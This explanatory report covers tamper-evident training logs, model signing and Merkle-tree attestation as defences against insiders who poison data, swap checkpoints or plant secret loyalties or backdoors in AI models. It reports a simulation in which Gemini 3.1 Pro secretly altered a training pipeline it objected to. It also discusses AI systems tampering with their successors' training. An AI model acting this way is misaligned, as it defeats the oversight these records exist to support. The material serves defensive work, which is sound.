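# Tamper-evident records and attestation for changes to AI model training

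## How a model can be changed from inside, and what a record of training is for

A training record documents how an AI model came to behave as it does. It lists which data went in, which code ran, who approved the run and which files came out. The record is tamper-evident if later changes to it leave a trace that a checker can find. It is accompanied by attestations, which are statements about a file or a run signed by a named person, a program or a chip. The signature lets a reader tell where the statement came from and whether it has changed since. Many of these techniques, such as the public logs that browsers use to catch forged website certificates, come from outside AI.

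Tamper-evident records and attestation address a narrow problem. Developers constantly change their models by retraining them, and an insider with legitimate access to the training systems could make a change that the developer's rules do not permit without telling anyone.

### How a model is made

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its artificial neurons acts on the next. Nobody types these numbers in. Training starts them at random values and then nudges them, step after step, to reduce the model's error on a small batch of examples. In its simplest form, one step is

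new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient measures how fast the error grows as that weight grows, and the learning rate sets the size of the nudge. With a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.50 moves to 0.48. A large model makes billions of these adjustments at every step. From time to time the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights, usually together with the running averages it needs to carry on from the same point. If a machine fails at step 7,300 and the last checkpoint dates from step 7,000, training resumes at 7,000.

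The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text. Post-training, which adapts the model for use, includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) and reinforcement learning (in which a scoring program or human raters reward good outputs and penalize bad ones). The developer then combines the model with other software, releases it, and keeps updating it, often with more fine-tuning.

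Most leading companies keep the details of their training secret, so the best public figures come from open projects. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights. Pre-training used 7.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.9 million examples, 128 at a time. A later stage trained the model on 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and one round of reinforcement learning used 29,800 prompts over 1,400 steps. The team published six checkpoints, one from each major stage.

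The later stages are small, and teams repeat them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days from the start of training to final evaluation. Post-training took only nine of those days, and the team ran each of its stages several times with different settings. The paper calls the whole history (every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency) the "model flow". Because repeated runs are routine, an extra fine-tuning run used to make a hidden change would look like ordinary work.

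### Where an insider could interfere

Whoever controls the examples, the code, the scoring or the stored weights controls what the training step produces. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard training data as the main route for an attack. Poisoning pre-training data takes no inside access, since anyone can put text on the public web, but the attacker cannot control whether that text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so reaching it usually takes an insider, who can also read the filtering code and write examples that will pass it. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web data, but they offer no measurements to support this.

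An insider can also weaken the data filter without touching the data, either by replacing it with a worse one or by corrupting the examples used to train it. The weaker filter then lets in poisoned data that someone else has planted in outside sources. Another option is to change the training code, which sets the files to load, their order and the learning rate. A single added line can load an extra file. In reinforcement learning, the grader matters as much as the data, because changing how it scores answers changes what the model learns from the same prompts.

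An attacker can also alter or replace checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry little about crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because these make the model's error jump and developers keep earlier checkpoints to compare. They are more concerned that an attacker could train a poisoned model separately and substitute its file for the legitimate one. Such a model can perform normally on every routine test. Some pipelines also change weights without a training step. Liu and colleagues made one of their six checkpoints by averaging three others, so a bad file among the three would have affected the result.

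The last target is the served model, the copy that answers users, along with its system prompt, or standing instructions. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) says swapping the served model is probably the easiest attack where a company cannot reliably prevent such swaps. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies could not reliably prevent them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 the company had built a prototype, running on live traffic, that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights.

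### What the change could be for

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. Subversion ranges from a general political slant, to backdoors, where a trigger phrase sets off bad behavior, to secret loyalties. Evaluators can find a general political slant by asking enough political questions.

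*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, may be a state, a company or one executive. A loyalty may operate in every conversation or only under certain conditions, such as after a password. The resulting behavior ranges from one fixed action to whatever the model judges would help the principal most. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the position paper that the agenda summarizes, leaves intent out of the definition in its abstract. Intent matters for training records because a loyalty that someone installed came in through some dataset, grader or file, while one that arose by accident may have no such entry to find. xAI gave an accidental explanation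 for its Grok 4 model's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, have already trained narrow loyalties into models of three sizes, and auditors who could only question the models mostly missed them. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme on a principal's behalf across many situations, but expected that to change soon. Forethought's worst case would come later, once AI systems do most AI research, when a secretly loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors to pass on its loyalty.

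### Who the insiders are

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes an official US definition of an insider that covers anyone who does harm through "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly". The word "unwittingly" means the definition includes an engineer whose account someone else is using.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and nation-states as the most likely, though the categories overlap, because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. Engineers and junior researchers have direct access to the data and the weights, and they draw less scrutiny than a chief executive. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business need, and pressure the people who would review it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts senior executives and technical leads at the top of its ranking, along with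 state actors, and adds that these company roles will be among the last to be automated. If that ranking is right, a log that the chief executive can order someone to rewrite does not protect against one of the top-ranked groups.

AI agents now belong on the list too, because developers let them write training code and run experiments. In a simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a training pipeline it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never altered it secretly.

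### Why theft got the attention

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and systems free of unauthorized changes) and availability (keeping the service up). Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI companies have neglected integrity. Outages cost money the same day, so market pressure already leads companies to protect availability. A well-known RAND report on securing model weights covers confidentiality, with a threat model and graded levels of defense, but integrity had no equivalent when Banerjee and Aarne wrote. In October, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported an alleged attempt by an insider to make recordings. Even in response to this insider case, researchers called for tighter control of sensitive information, which protects confidentiality rather than integrity.

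Theft is also easier to picture and to watch for than poisoning. At two bytes per weight, a thief has to move about 32 gigabytes out of the building to steal a 16-billion-weight model, while a poisoner takes nothing out and may bring in less than a megabyte. Poisoning also leaves little to see afterwards, because its effect is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

The main argument for keeping records is that if inspecting the finished model cannot rule out tampering, the evidence has to come from the training process. Forethought compares a company that only audits its finished models, one that also prevents swaps, and one that does both and tracks all the data that goes into training. It expects anything short of full tracking to prove insufficient eventually, partly because auditors can use saved data to work out what to look for. This argument is about likely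 attacks, and no company has yet publicly tested it against a real one. But developers have begun to act on it. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, partly to make sure that no insider, outside attacker or AI model has manipulated its training.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three tools from cryptography do much of the work.

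A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one letter gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint. So a company can hash an approved checkpoint and later check that the served copy has the same hash. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with and the history needs its own record.

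A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Suppose a release manager signs the sentence "I approve the checkpoint with hash 2cf24dba…" Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the sentence changes. The signature does not prove that the manager was at the keyboard or read the test results.

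A commitment fixes something now so that its owner can reveal it later. The owner combines the data m with a long random number r and publishes c = hash(r, m). A company could commit to its learning rate in March and keep it secret until an auditor asks in September. The auditor then receives r and m, recomputes the hash and compares it with c. The random number prevents a competitor from finding the learning rate by hashing every plausible value and seeing which one matches c.

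None of these tools stops anyone from deleting a file. A tamper-proof record cannot be altered at all, while a tamper-evident record cannot be altered without detection, like a jar with a paper seal across the lid. Banerjee and Aarne ask for "tamper-proof" tracking, as does Forethought. Against an administrator with full control of the machines, detecting tampering is more realistic than preventing it, but detection works only if somebody outside that administrator's control holds a copy of the seal.

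### One run, five questions

In an invented but realistic case, a company approves a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, or 1.28 million examples. Before the run starts, an engineer adds 250 examples that appear in no approved dataset, or roughly one example in 5,000. (About that many poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a pre-training experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite.) Shuffled in at random, the added examples appear in about 250 steps, or 2.5% of the run. Training still stops at step 10,000, the error falls as usual, and the company saves the new checkpoint and releases it.

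A record of this run must be tested against five separate questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

1. **Was the record altered?** The log may have listed the true dataset at first. The engineer could have gone back that evening and pasted in the hash of the approved one.
2. **Is it complete?** Perhaps the engineer left the approved run alone and trained the finished checkpoint a little longer on the 250 examples, on a spare machine, with logging off. Every entry in the log is then genuine, and the one that matters is missing.
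3. **Is it true of the computation?** A program can hash the approved file, write that hash in the log, and train on a different file. Nobody has touched the log since, and it was wrong from the start.
4. **Was the change authorized?** Suppose the 250 examples do appear in the log. A reader still needs to know what the company's rules required, who signed, and whether they signed before or after the additions.
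5. **Was it well meant?** The examples might fix the way the model writes dates, added in a hurry by someone who skipped the paperwork. They might teach it to favor one supplier, with an executive's signature on the approval.

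## Choosing what to record and who must sign it

Those five questions can be answered from a log only if someone decided in advance to record the relevant facts. If the company in the invented case logs the name of its dataset but not a hash, adding the 250 examples doesn't change the log. The table lists the entries a useful record needs and what each one guards against.

| Entry | What goes unseen without it |
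|---|---|
| Hash and source of each dataset | Examples that someone added, removed or edited; text written by a model that passes on its own traits |
| Filters and transformations | A weakened filter, or a conversion script that alters the data after its approval |
| Order of the examples | An order chosen to steer the training, although every example is an approved one |
| Random seeds | Someone repeating the same job many times and keeping the run they like |
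| Code and settings | An extra line that loads another file; a longer run; a higher learning rate |
| Software environment | An altered library underneath unaltered training code |
| Reward models and graders | A new scoring rule applied to the approved prompts |
| Checkpoints, each with the hash of its parent | A file trained elsewhere and substituted partway through |
| Quantized (compressed) copies | Behavior that appears or changes only in the version users receive |
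| System prompts | An instruction, or a backdoor's trigger phrase, added without touching the weights |

Most of these entries are small. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so separate hashes for the 1.28 million examples in the invented run take up 41 megabytes. They are worth the space because a program can use them to pick out the 250 new examples, while a single hash for the whole dataset would only let a reader tell that the file changed.

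### Sources and compressed copies

A dataset can carry a trait that nobody would find by reading it. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) told one copy of a model to prefer pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained other copies on 7,500 of those lists, none of which contained the word "panda". When asked for a favorite animal, these copies gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for copies trained on an ordinary model's numbers. This effect, called subliminal learning, works best when the model writing the data and the model learning from it share a base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to record which model wrote each synthetic example. A reviewer who found nothing wrong with the panda lists might well object after seeing which model wrote them. For web data, Banerjee and Aarne ask for a stable source address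 and a timestamp.

The same experiment shows why each compressed copy needs its own entry. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, so the model takes less memory to run. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values. When Masud and Shefa compressed their panda-preferring models to 4 bits, one standard method raised the probability of "panda" to about 64% and another cut it to about 29%, although the two methods produced rounding errors of nearly the same size. At 8 bits, the preference stayed roughly the same.

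Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found a similar split in ordinary 4-bit copies of three small chat models. One copy refused more often than its original, another was more likely to continue a harmful answer that the experimenter had started, and the third showed no significant change. Rounding caused these changes by accident, but Egashira and colleagues, whom both papers cite, have deliberately built models that behave well until somebody compresses them. A company that tests and signs only the full-precision weights has therefore not tested or signed the compressed version that its users reach. Kaya concludes that each compressed build needs its own comparison with the original.

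### Order and seeds

Two training runs can use the same examples and still produce different models if the order differs. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small network on an arithmetic task and varied only the order of the examples. With two fixed orders, it reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems. With a fresh random shuffle on every pass, it reached 0.30%, and with a deliberately unhelpful order it learned nothing. This is one researcher's result on one toy task, and nobody should expect gaps that large in a language model. But LeDoux also cites 2021 security research in which Shumailov and colleagues degraded and manipulated models purely by reordering their data.

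Ordinary reshuffling seems to matter much less. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave copies of the same base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different random order for each copy. The copies refused almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The reason to log the order is therefore to catch an order that somebody chose deliberately. The log has to record the order in which the program read the examples, because a hash of the dataset file stays the same however the program shuffles them. For the invented run, recording the order takes about 5 megabytes.

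A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order in which the data is shuffled. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, a small model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings scored 0.73 or 0.82 on a test of harmfulness, depending on the seed. An insider could therefore run an approved job ten times and release the model with the weakest refusals. Every hash in the released model's entry would still match its approval. Only a record of all ten runs, with their seeds, would show that the insider had chosen among them.

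*PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pre-training runs with different seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modeling "largely stable" across them, with some exceptions. Changing the seed has little effect on overall ability but can considerably change narrower behavior, such as which prompts a model refuses.

### The cost of keeping checkpoints

A training recipe is much smaller than a model's weights, but a company that keeps only the recipe and deletes the checkpoint cannot count on getting the same model back. Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run twice on their own machines, using the original seed, data and code. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from different seeds do, because graphics processors do not perform a long calculation identically every time and the differences build up.

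Keeping everything takes a lot of storage, though. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing, at each training step, some or all of the weights before and after, the gradients, the optimizer's running averages, the settings, the error, the seeds and the batch of data. They expect "major storage bottlenecks". At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so copies from 100 steps take 81 terabytes. If the invented run used a model of that size, saving all 10,000 steps would take 8.1 petabytes. Many training programs also keep two running averages per weight at four bytes each, and saving those adds 3.24 terabytes to every copy.

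A developer can save storage by keeping full copies at intervals and logging a hash of the weights more often. The hash takes up almost no space, but computing it means reading all 810 gigabytes. The weights can't be recovered from the hash, so an investigator who later wants to run the model as it stood between two saved copies would have to reconstruct them, and could use the hash only to confirm that the reconstruction is exact.

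### Three designs

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins with a bank whose chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to work out which version of the model was running, with which prompt and on whose approval. The evidence is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email. The paper proposes a single chronological log of both technical events and human decisions.

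Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system and the actor behind it, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment it concerns, and a free-form field for details. It also includes the previous event's hash and its own, which makes later edits detectable. A signature is optional. Small programs called emitters write the technical events. One runs in the training code and records the start of fine-tuning, each pass through the data, each evaluation and each saved checkpoint, with the code version, settings and results.

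People write the decisions, which come in three types. An approval authorizes a dataset, a model version or a wider release. A risk waiver allows a departure from a standard control, with limits on its duration or scope. An attestation states a fact, for example that the evaluation was complete or that the company holds a license for the data. Each decision names its owner, the reason, the models or datasets it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. Because decisions and technical events share identifiers, a reader can put all the records for one model in order and check whether the approval came before the release. A company can also require this order by treating a release as valid only if an earlier approval covers it.

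This helps a lot to establish whether a change was authorized. It protects less against a hostile employee, because the design mainly addresses lost and scattered paperwork. In the small Python version that Ojewale and colleagues published, logging is off unless an engineer adds one argument to the training script. Hashing a dataset's contents is also optional. The engineer with the 250 examples could use the software as intended and record only a dataset name and a row count.

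Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, are more suspicious, although their suspicion falls on outsiders: the strangers who supply a company with models, datasets and software packages. They ask for six claims about how a model came to be:

- the datasets, with versions or hashes and the rules for sampling from them;
- the training scripts, configuration and code version;
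- the software packages and the base image of the machine;
- the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and seeds, in hashed form;
- the type of processor and its driver versions, also hashed;
- the start and end times, a checksum of the training logs and the hashes of the output files.

Six more claims cover release: the model's name and hash, its file format, whether it contains its own code, the results of malware scans, a summary of tests, and the permissions it needs to run. The supplier signs the training claims and ties them to the model's hash so that nobody can attach them to another file. A step called the promotion gate then checks the evidence and allows, quarantines or blocks the file. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists the missing claims.

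The paper presents a position and a plan for testing it but has no results yet, so it is unknown how often such a gate would delay legitimate work. The twelve claims also leave gaps for insider changes, because they have no field for the person who approved the run and do not mention reward models or graders. Ojewale and colleagues cover both the approver and these components. Commitments would also keep the settings secret better than plain hashes, since a competitor could guess the settings and check whether the hashes match.

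Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every modification and filter applied to the data, so that an investigator who later finds poisoned data can trace it to the step that let it in. They do not specify a format for the log. They also want more than one person to authorize any change to a dataset, any update to a data filter and any release to production. For releases, they say someone independent should confirm that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint, and the log should record who approved it, which tests were run and how the model is meant to behave. They concede that many of their measures slow engineers down, and say this is one reason companies have not adopted them.

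### How a signed statement works

Software companies already sign the programs they distribute, and the same tools work on models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts signed claims by content. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim states the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim reports a property of the model, such as a test score. Every claim includes the phrase "as attested by identity A", so the reader has to decide whether to trust A before believing the claim. If A lied, the signature links the false claim to A, and readers know to stop trusting A.

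With current open-source tools, signing a model goes as follows.

1. The signing program hashes each file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). It lists the hashes in a manifest. For extremely large files, it can hash portions separately.
2. It puts the hashes into a statement. A common format comes from in-toto, a project for recording how software was made. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the statement a subject (the files), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). Software matches the subject by hash alone. Renaming a file therefore changes nothing, while altering one bit separates it from the claim.
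3. The signer proves who they are. Sigstore's *Overview* describes how its free service does this. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, and the signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. A certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate tying the public key to an email address, a service account or an automated workflow. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
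4. The program signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. It sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to a public log that accepts additions but no edits.

Someone who receives the model checks that the signature fits the public key in the certificate, that the certificate names the expected identity, that Sigstore's authority issued the certificate, and that the entry is in the public log. The reader's software then hashes the files on disk again and compares them with the manifest. The identity check is easy to skip and matters most here, because an unauthorized engineer's signature is as mathematically valid as a release manager's. The company needs a written policy stating whose signature counts for which kind of claim. In-toto's maintainers, writing for the software-security framework SLSA (2023), point out that people often mistake in-toto for just a file format and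 overlook the checking procedures it also defines.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) adapted these tools to models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that covers a whole bundle of weights, settings and datasets. Publishers can sign with Sigstore or with their own keys and certificates. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025. According to OpenSSF, Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is also experimenting with model signing.

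This adoption mostly concerns integrity. A customer can confirm that a downloaded model is the one NVIDIA released and has not been altered since. When the specification came out in June 2025, fields for training data sources and hardware were still planned. CoSAI places integrity at the lowest of three levels of maturity, below signatures that link each model to its parents and below full records of development that software can check against a policy.

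For changes made inside a company, when a model is signed matters as much as the format. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. A signature applied only at publication would then certify the tampered file. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after its weights are created and again at publication. It also recommends signing every fine-tuned, distilled or quantized descendant as a separate model.

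### Whose name is on the signature

Whoever steals a long-lived signing key can sign as its owner until somebody notices. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example. Sigstore's keys are each used for a single signing, so there is little to steal. But a thief who takes over an engineer's login can request new certificates in the engineer's name. Sigstore's *Security model* says that this misuse is detectable because every certificate goes into a public log, but that account owners, not Sigstore, have to watch the log. A company would therefore want a program that sends engineers a daily list of everything signed in their names.

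Developers with trade secrets may not want their training activity or their employees' email addresses in a public log. OMS lets them run a private copy of Sigstore or use their own certificates instead. But the company's own administrators then control the certificate authority, and one of them could issue a certificate in a colleague's name.

Training jobs often run under a service account that a whole team can use. If twelve people can start jobs with that account and the certificate names only the account, the signature doesn't show which of them started a given job. The entry should therefore name both the account that ran the job and the person who launched it, and each pipeline should have its own account.

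When an AI agent works through an engineer's login, Sigstore issues the certificate to the engineer's email address, and the signature doesn't show which of them signed. If the agent alters a training pipeline without permission, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the record will attribute the change to the engineer. An engineer who made such a change could also blame the agent. Sigstore already lets automated systems log in as themselves, so a company can give every agent its own identity and log the model version behind it and the person who assigned the task. Approvals need stricter controls, such as requiring the approver to touch a physical security key, which an agent with a borrowed login cannot do. Two agents running the same model should never count as two approvers, because both would share any hidden loyalty in that model.

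### Two approvers and a complete entry

Requiring two approvers prevents one dishonest employee from approving a change alone. The second signature adds little if the approvers are not independent, for example because both report to the engineer or executive who wants the change. Emergencies will also happen, and if a company provides no legitimate way to bypass the rule, people will find illegitimate ones. The risk waiver described by Ojewale and colleagues suits this case because it records who overrode the control, why, and the limits of the exception in the same log.

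Approvers also need something they can realistically review, and nobody reads 1.28 million examples. If the 250 were already in the file and a reviewer read 1,000 random examples, the chance of seeing at least one of them would be about 18%. Hashes for individual examples help a great deal when a dataset updates an earlier approved version, because software can filter out everything a previous review covered and show the approver only what is new.

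Here is what a full entry for the invented run might look like, with the hashes cut to four characters.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change request | CR-318, opened by L. Moreau, March 2, 09:14 |
| Stated purpose | Better answers about invoices and refunds; no change to refusals or other topics |
| Parent weights | assistant-6, hash a41f |
| Dataset | invoices-3, 1,280,000 examples, hash 7c90; list of example hashes, hash e2d8 |
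| Sources | 1,100,000 licensed support transcripts; 180,000 examples written by assistant-5, hash 06bb |
| Filters | screen-2.4, hash 93ce |
| Code and settings | Code version 5d17; 10,000 steps of 128 examples; learning rate 0.00001; seed 4471 |
| Environment | Machine image, hash c8a2 |
| Grader | None (supervised fine-tuning) |
| First approver | T. Adeyemi, data integrity, signed March 3, 11:02 |
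| Second approver | K. Lindqvist, model release, signed March 3, 15:40 |
| Run | Job 90112, launched by L. Moreau, March 4, 08:00; signed by the training service |
| Order used | List of example numbers, hash b730 |
| Child weights | assistant-6.1, hash 1e5b |
| Tests | Invoice, refusal and general tests; report, hash 4fd0 |
| Served copy | 8-bit version, hash d26c; system prompt, hash 88e1; signed by the release service |

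The entry has to be completed in stages, because nobody knows the hash of the child weights until training ends. Moreau signs the request. Adeyemi and Lindqvist sign everything from the change request down to the grader, so their approval covers only dataset 7c90, even if another file is later named "invoices-3". The training service adds the run, the order and the child weights. The entry should include the stated purpose because, although anyone can write an innocent one, testers can check the model against it. If assistant-6.1 refuses fewer requests than its parent, for example, it has departed from what the approvers signed, whatever the reason.

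Suppose Moreau adds the 250 examples on the evening of March 3. The file's hash will no longer be 7c90, even if Moreau deletes 250 others to keep the count at 1,280,000. A training service that hashes the file it loads will record the mismatch, and a stricter one will not start training. Moreau can then only request a new approval, which would show the 250 examples to two people, or make the service log the approved hash anyway, which would leave every signature valid but the line about the data false.

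## Keeping the log so that no one can rewrite it unnoticed

Moreau could also leave the training service alone, let it record the mismatch, and edit the log afterwards. Whether anyone notices depends on how the company keeps the log.

The simplest protection is a hash chain, which Ojewale and colleagues use in their design. The program that writes the log stores a hash beside each entry and computes it from the entry's text together with the hash before it:

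chain value 4 = hash(chain value 3, entry 4)

If Moreau changes entry 4, chain value 4 no longer matches it. Correcting that value makes value 5 wrong, and so on to the end of the log, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find a break.

But Moreau can recompute the chain too, because the calculation uses no secret and a laptop can process a million short entries in seconds. With write access to the whole file, Moreau can recalculate every value from the fourth onward so that the falsified log still passes the check. Signed entries make this harder, because Moreau would also need the signing keys, but an administrator of the training service may hold the service's key. Moreau can also delete the last few entries without recalculating anything.

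An old chain value exposes the forgery if somebody keeps it where Moreau can't reach it. If an auditor noted the last value on Tuesday, the chain that Moreau rewrites on Wednesday won't contain it. But checking a long chain is slow. To confirm that the first of 1,048,576 entries led to the value the auditor noted, a program has to process a hash for every later entry, or about 34 megabytes of hashes.

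### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree, invented by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the same check much shorter. Suppose the log of the example run has eight entries: the change request (1), the two approvals (2 and 3), the start of the run with the dataset's hash (4), the order of the examples (5), the new weights (6), the test report (7) and the served copy (8). A program hashes each entry to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains.

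```
                       root
                /                \
          H1234                    H5678
         /     \                  /     \
      H12       H34            H56       H78
     /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
   H1    H2  H3    H4       H5    H6  H7    H8
```

The last hash, the root, depends on every entry. The log's keeper signs it along with the time and the number of entries, and gives the signed root to anyone who may later want to check the log. *RFC 9162*, a 2021 technical specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines two proofs that a reader can then ask for.

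An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Say an auditor has the signed root and a copy of entry 6. The keeper sends three hashes, H5, H78 and H1234, and the auditor's program does the rest:

1. Hash entry 6 to get H6.
2. Hash H5 and H6 together to get H56.
3. Hash H56 and H78 together to get H5678.
4. Hash H1234 and H5678 together, and compare the result with the signed root.

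If the two match, entry 6 is in the log exactly as the auditor has it. To pass off a different entry 6, Moreau would need to find other hashes that produce the same root, which is impractical. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the keeper has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor saved a signed root when the log had six entries. The tree was smaller then, and its root was the hash of H1234 and H56. Two entries later, the keeper sends H1234, H56 and H78, and the auditor's program makes two calculations:

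old root = hash(H1234, H56)

new root = hash(H1234, hash(H56, H78))

If both results match the signed roots, the first six entries are unchanged. If Moreau has since changed entry 4, H1234 is different, and no choice of hashes will produce both the old root and the new one. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, this proof takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Before hashing, the program puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without those bytes, someone could present the pair H5 and H6 as a log entry, because it would hash to H56.

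### The DigiNotar break-in

Most practical experience with such logs comes from the web. A browser that connects to a bank needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. That evidence is a certificate, issued by a certificate authority, that ties a public key to the bank's domain name. Laurie explained in *Certificate Transparency* (2014) that browsers trusted several hundred authorities, any of which could vouch for any domain.

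*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports an investigation into the failure of one certificate authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, and issued a first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar detected the breach on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew of and thought it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for Google's domains, which someone used for weeks to impersonate Google to about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran, until a copy appeared in public on August 28.

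DigiNotar could not establish what else the intruder had signed. It generally kept its logs on the same servers where the intruder had gained full administrative rights, and the investigators found signs of tampering. They could use suspicious entries as clues, but finding none did not rule out unauthorized activity. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

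Nobody could reliably tell true certificates from false ones, so all the authorities' certificates had to be discarded, including those that the Dutch government used. Laurie recounts that for a time people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20. An AI company that keeps its training log on its training servers risks a similar position after a break-in. It would have to discard every model made since the intruder arrived or keep using them without evidence that they are sound.

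### Public logs for certificates

That November, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, by the Google engineers Laurie and Langley (2011), proposed publishing every certificate in a log that anyone could check. They wanted to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. The proposal grew into certificate transparency, which usually works as follows.

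1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate, called a precertificate, to several public logs.
2. Each log's server returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the certificate and issues it.
4. A browser that receives the certificate checks the timestamps and refuses to connect if there are too few.
5. Each log's server adds the entry to its tree and signs the new root.
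6. Programs called monitors download the new entries. Some look for certificates that a domain's owner never ordered, and others check that the logs keep their promises.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published the first specification, *RFC 6962*, in 2013. *RFC 6962* states that the logs let interested parties detect false certificates but do not prevent them.

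The signed timestamp was a compromise. Google's engineers first wanted each certificate to carry a full inclusion proof, but a log runs on machines in several places, and synchronizing them after a failure could take hours or even days. Certificate authorities would not wait that long. On the blog ImperialViolet (2012), Langley acknowledged that the timestamp shifts the problem from an authority that doesn't publish to a log operator that promises to publish and then doesn't. A reader can detect this by requesting an inclusion proof after the deadline.

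Training logs don't need this compromise. A fine-tuning run that lasts hours can wait a few seconds for its approval to enter the tree, and the training service can require the inclusion proof before starting the run.

The web is also moving away from delayed logging. Let's Encrypt (2025), a large certificate authority, describes a newer log design that removes the permitted delay and costs much less to run. DeBlasio (2025) reported for the Chrome team in *Discussion* that three operators had such logs approved or in use in Chrome by November 2025.

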